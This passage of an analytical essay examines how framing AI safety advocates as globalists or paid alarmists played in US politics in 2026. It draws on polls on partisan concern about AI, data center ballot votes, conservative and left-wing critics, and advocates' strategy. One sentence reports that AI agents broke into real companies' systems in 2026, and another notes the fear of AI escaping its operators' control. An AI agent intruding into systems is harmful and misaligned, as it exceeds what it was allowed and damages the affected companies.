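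The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep to the pact. CAISSI would be the obvious body to do it, but it has no permanent head, and its budget is smaller than what Public First spent on one Manhattan primary.

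## Effects on public opinion and on the debate

The charge that AI safety advocates are globalists or paid alarmists could change public opinion in two main ways. It shifts attention from the danger to the person describing it, so a listener who learns that a billionaire paid for a warning may never ask whether it is true. It also makes a technical question partisan. Few people can judge whether an AI model might escape its operators' control, but nearly all Americans have an opinion of Donald Trump, and once he calls the danger a hoax they can take a position without learning anything about AI. Talk of a race with China may have a separate effect, by making caution seem to help a rival.

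### Experiments on attacks, party cues and the AI race

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested how personal attacks on scientists affect people's opinion of their claims. They gave 439 college students, and then 199 adults, a series of scientific claims. Some claims came with criticism of the evidence, some with an attack on the scientist, and some with both. Personal attacks lowered participants' opinion of a claim about as much as criticism of the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest lowered it about as much as alleging fraud.

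That finding is unfavorable for AI safety advocates, because the claim about wealthy donors alleges a conflict of interest. But the participants knew nothing else about the scientists and heard no reply to the allegations, whereas Americans hear about AI from many people, including critics with financial interests of their own.

In a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, 4,531 American partisans read arguments on 24 policy issues. Some also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions often moved opinion more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not participants knew that their leader disagreed. If AI is like those issues, Trump can reduce Republicans' support for regulation, but a good argument for it will still persuade them about as well as it would have without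 his opposition.

A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, more directly tested the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Some respondents read a short article making that argument, some read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read no article. The articles changed opinions very little. Only people who had read about the dangers clearly preferred cooperation with China to more spending on military AI, and many respondents saw no conflict between the two.

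None of these three experiments tested the globalist framing, and two did not concern AI. They also measured opinions within minutes, while a party divide can take years to develop. In the late 1990s Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. Trump puts warnings about AI in the same category as warnings about global warming, so polls taken a few weeks after his speech can't rule out a similar divide over AI.

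### Whether Republicans moved toward Trump's position

For years Republicans were the more worried party. Pew Research Center figures, reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), show that the parties had converged by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited. The Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen. Investors developed their case against AI safety advocates during those years, but Trump also returned to the White House, and people tend to worry less about a technology when they trust the government in charge of it. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about Washington's ability to regulate AI.

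In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The best evidence from after the UN speech is a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey center. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view. The total barely changed, but the difference between the parties grew, a trend that also appears in three earlier polls from YouGov (2026).

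| Polling dates, 2026 | Republicans who say "too fast" or "too quickly" | Democrats | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–11 | 68% | 77% | 9 | YouGov |
| May 29–June 1 | 66% | 71% | 5 | YouGov |
| Late July | 56% | 68% | 12 | YouGov |
| September 24–28 | 54% | 76% | 22 | Labow |

Republicans became less worried in 2026, but mostly before Trump took up the subject in September. The share who were worried fell 12 points between early May and late July. It was only two points lower in late September, after Trump's "hoax" posts and his speech, and that difference could easily be chance. The gap between the parties grew after July mostly because more Democrats became worried.

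The comparison is rough because the pollsters worded their questions and recruited people differently. A critic of Trump could reasonably argue that he kept Republican concern from rising, since Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay reached members of both parties but only Democrats seem to have become more worried. However, some Democrats may have become more worried because Trump told them not to be.

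Republicans have not adopted his view of regulation. Most voters want new federal rules for AI, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll summarized in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese report on the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), puts support for stricter regulation at 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans. A third of Republicans thought the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a polling project aligned with Democrats, also found 61 percent of Republicans in favor of more regulation. Among all respondents, 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less.

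*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. Among Republicans, 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation and 18 percent chose innovation. Forty percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, far below the 77 percent who approved of his overall performance, but only 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. Those undecided Republicans are the people most likely to follow a party cue in the next few years.

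Democrats and Republicans already differ in how strongly they feel about AI's risks. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The September figures count only people with much stronger concerns, so they don't show that Republicans changed their minds over the summer. Someone can think AI is somewhat risky without caring enough for it to affect their vote.

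#### China and the United Nations in the polls

Few Americans accept the argument that the country must develop AI quickly because of China. When Fox News asked voters to choose, 8 in 10 wanted careful development and 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, though Republicans cared about it more than Democrats did.

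Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for safety rules. Eighty-six percent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The question did not specify how much slower development would be or mention a rival who might catch up. Support would probably be lower if the question stated that the standards would give China a six-month lead.

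Trump is closer to public opinion on international control. Navigator Research let people pick the three institutions they trusted most to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Only 21 percent chose an international organization such as one run by the United Nations, the same share as chose AI companies. An attack on UN control could therefore do well with voters, but it doesn't address the kind of regulation most of them want.

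### The rise in attention after September

AI became more important to the public despite the backlash against AI safety advocates. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, which suggests that the issue's importance rose more in one week that September than in the previous year. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress grew from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation was still far ahead, at 61 percent.

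The two polls can't separate the effects of Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and Trump's attacks, because all three came within a week. Trump's posts may even have helped the advocates by showing tens of millions of people that the subject mattered to the president.

Neither party clearly owned the issue that month. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, although Rasmussen's results usually lean Republican. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Candidates of either party had a reason to favor regulation, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*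 (2026) found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided with the industry on only one (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire). That one was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' main complaints.

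People could oppose data centers over electricity costs whether or not they believed that AI could kill anyone. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. More people named electricity costs than job losses as their biggest worry.

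The votes are therefore weak evidence about extinction fears but good evidence that many people distrust the AI industry for reasons they did not get from effective altruists, such as their own electric bills. Many Republicans share this distrust. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, puts Republican opposition to data centers at 47 percent and uses that figure to dispute Trump's claim that Democrats invented the backlash.

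### The division among conservatives

The investors who call AI safety advocates globalists have rivals on the right who see the investors as the disloyal elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has accused technology billionaires of wanting "techno-feudalism" and has called for federal action on AI, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 that Americanism could not coexist with a "transhumanist revolution" led by the technology industry. A year later the Pentagon also invoked "Americanism", but against effective altruists.

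Hawley also wrote a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would require developers to put advanced AI systems through a federal testing program before release. That requirement goes further than any of the state safety laws. A Republican senator's support for mandatory testing is hard to reconcile with the claim that donors on the left are behind the push for AI safety.

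Some religious conservatives object to the technology's purpose as well as its risks. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. That October Moore, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Their view differs from that of Peter Thiel, who thinks that fear of AI could bring the Antichrist to power.

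The share of rank-and-file Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly also fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year, although Republicans remained the most trusting group (Gallup, 2026).

Leicht predicted in late 2025 that AI would become a major political issue and that the investors would then lose ground to the populists, because Christian conservatives and people worried about jobs give Republicans votes in states they need, while software engineers mostly live in places where Republicans lose anyway. AI's importance in polls tripled over the next year, which supports the first part of that prediction.

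### Critics on the left

Left-wing critics of effective altruism share David Sacks's view that the movement is rich and insular. But they say its spending distracts governments from regulating companies properly, while he says it frightens people into regulating them too much.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) argues its point through a parody about drones. Governments regulated real drones by paying experienced aviation experts to study how drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood imagines that governments had instead funded young enthusiasts to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones, while the aviation experts lost their jobs and the jets kept crashing. In the parody, the drone companies also propose something like a cartel, supervised by their friends. That proposal resembles Marc Andreessen's theory of regulatory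 capture, but Greenwood wants more ordinary regulation and Andreessen wants less.

Other critics doubt that the feared systems are coming. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of utopia both help sell AI products by exaggerating what they can do. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced effective altruism and several related movements to eugenics, and argued that these movements' beliefs drive both the race to build superhuman AI and much of the worry about it.

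The claim that AI's dangers are hype became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. A separate claim is that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group.

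This also slightly supports Sacks's view, because it shows that warnings can raise fear. It doesn't address Greenwood's point about money, because a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which researchers to fund, even if readers can worry about both issues.

Unlike Sacks, who thinks the advocates are too extreme, Hauser thinks they aren't extreme enough. He argues for greater sacrifices by comparing an AI catastrophe to cancer and to Napoleon's invasion of Russia, emergencies in which people accept chemotherapy or burn their own crops to survive.

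These criticisms contradict one another. Advocates can't be both a front for AI companies and a serious threat to their business, unless the critics mean different advocates. Gyauch-Lewis condemns effective altruism and also mocks the White House for attacking it.

### How advocates changed their approach

Because critics attack the people who argue for AI safety, advocates have looked for different people to make the argument. Bannon and Beck signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, as did AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know the technology and are hard to portray as outsiders who want to hurt the industry, but critics still looked for ties between them and effective altruism.

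Company leaders are risky spokespeople for AI safety. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in them. Amodei's position as head of Anthropic drew attention to his essay, but it also led many people to assume he had something to gain from it.

Some people have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in early 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was outdated. Her husband used to run Open Philanthropy, so the remark attracted ridicule even from effective altruists. The timing suggests that the collapse of FTX had already damaged the label before Sacks began his campaign. But playing down a connection that anyone can look up makes the story about hidden donors more believable.

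Advocates have also courted Republicans. Two former congressmen, one from each party, lead Public First, the political network that favors AI safeguards, which has a separate super PAC for Republican candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. The effort gives Republican skeptics of the AI industry money and allies, but it hasn't made AI safety a Republican cause.

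#### Leicht's case for a deal

Leicht recommends an approach to the investors themselves. He endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, in which advocates would accept preemption of state AI laws and in return get federal rules on the safety of frontier models. Leicht thinks each side has a reason to agree:

- The investors are losing influence as AI becomes a bigger political issue, so they can't afford to waste money on fighting people who mostly like technology.
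- Advocates may find whoever replaces the investors harder to work with, because many populists understand the technology poorly and would restrict its use and export without making frontier models safer.
- While investors and populists disagree, outsiders can work with one camp to block the other. A united Republican party would leave them less room.

The argument depends on whether slowing AI in general makes it safer. Leicht thinks it mostly doesn't, but admits that someone who disagrees would have good reason to prefer the populists. An advocate who expects human extinction might gladly accept a clumsy ban on data centers. Other advocates could reasonably ask why they should trust people who call them a cult. Leicht tries to address this by asking them to look past the rhetoric.

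Both federal drafts of 2026 roughly matched what he had suggested. But the November elections strengthened the advocates' position and made it more tempting to wait for better terms.

### Funding, access and silence

The attacks don't seem to have cut off the advocates' money. Coefficient Giving expected to give away more in 2026 than in any previous year, and groups that favor AI safeguards outspent the investors' side in the midterms. Hostile attention may even help with fundraising, as it often does for political causes.

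Smaller groups have less protection. Tyler Johnston said that after OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project in 2025, insurers refused to cover the group against claims over what it publishes. Without that insurance, a single lawsuit over an accusation could force a watchdog to close. The subpoena arose from OpenAI's litigation rather than from rhetoric about globalists, but it reflected the same suspicion that someone was secretly paying the company's critics.

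Anthropic suffered the clearest loss of access. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In his announcement, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The contract dispute was real and probably would have ended badly without any theory about the movement. But Hegseth used the movement's name to justify a punishment that went far beyond ending a contract, and Anthropic had to go to court to fight it.

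Silence is harder to measure, because people who decide not to speak leave no record. Coxon said that some colleagues hid their fear, but didn't attribute this to attacks on advocates. People at AI companies have other reasons to be discreet, such as their salaries and shares. Johnston describes what followed the resignation as a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves express it once they see others do so. If he is right, many people had been staying quiet before September, and more of them spoke up during the weeks when the attacks were loudest.
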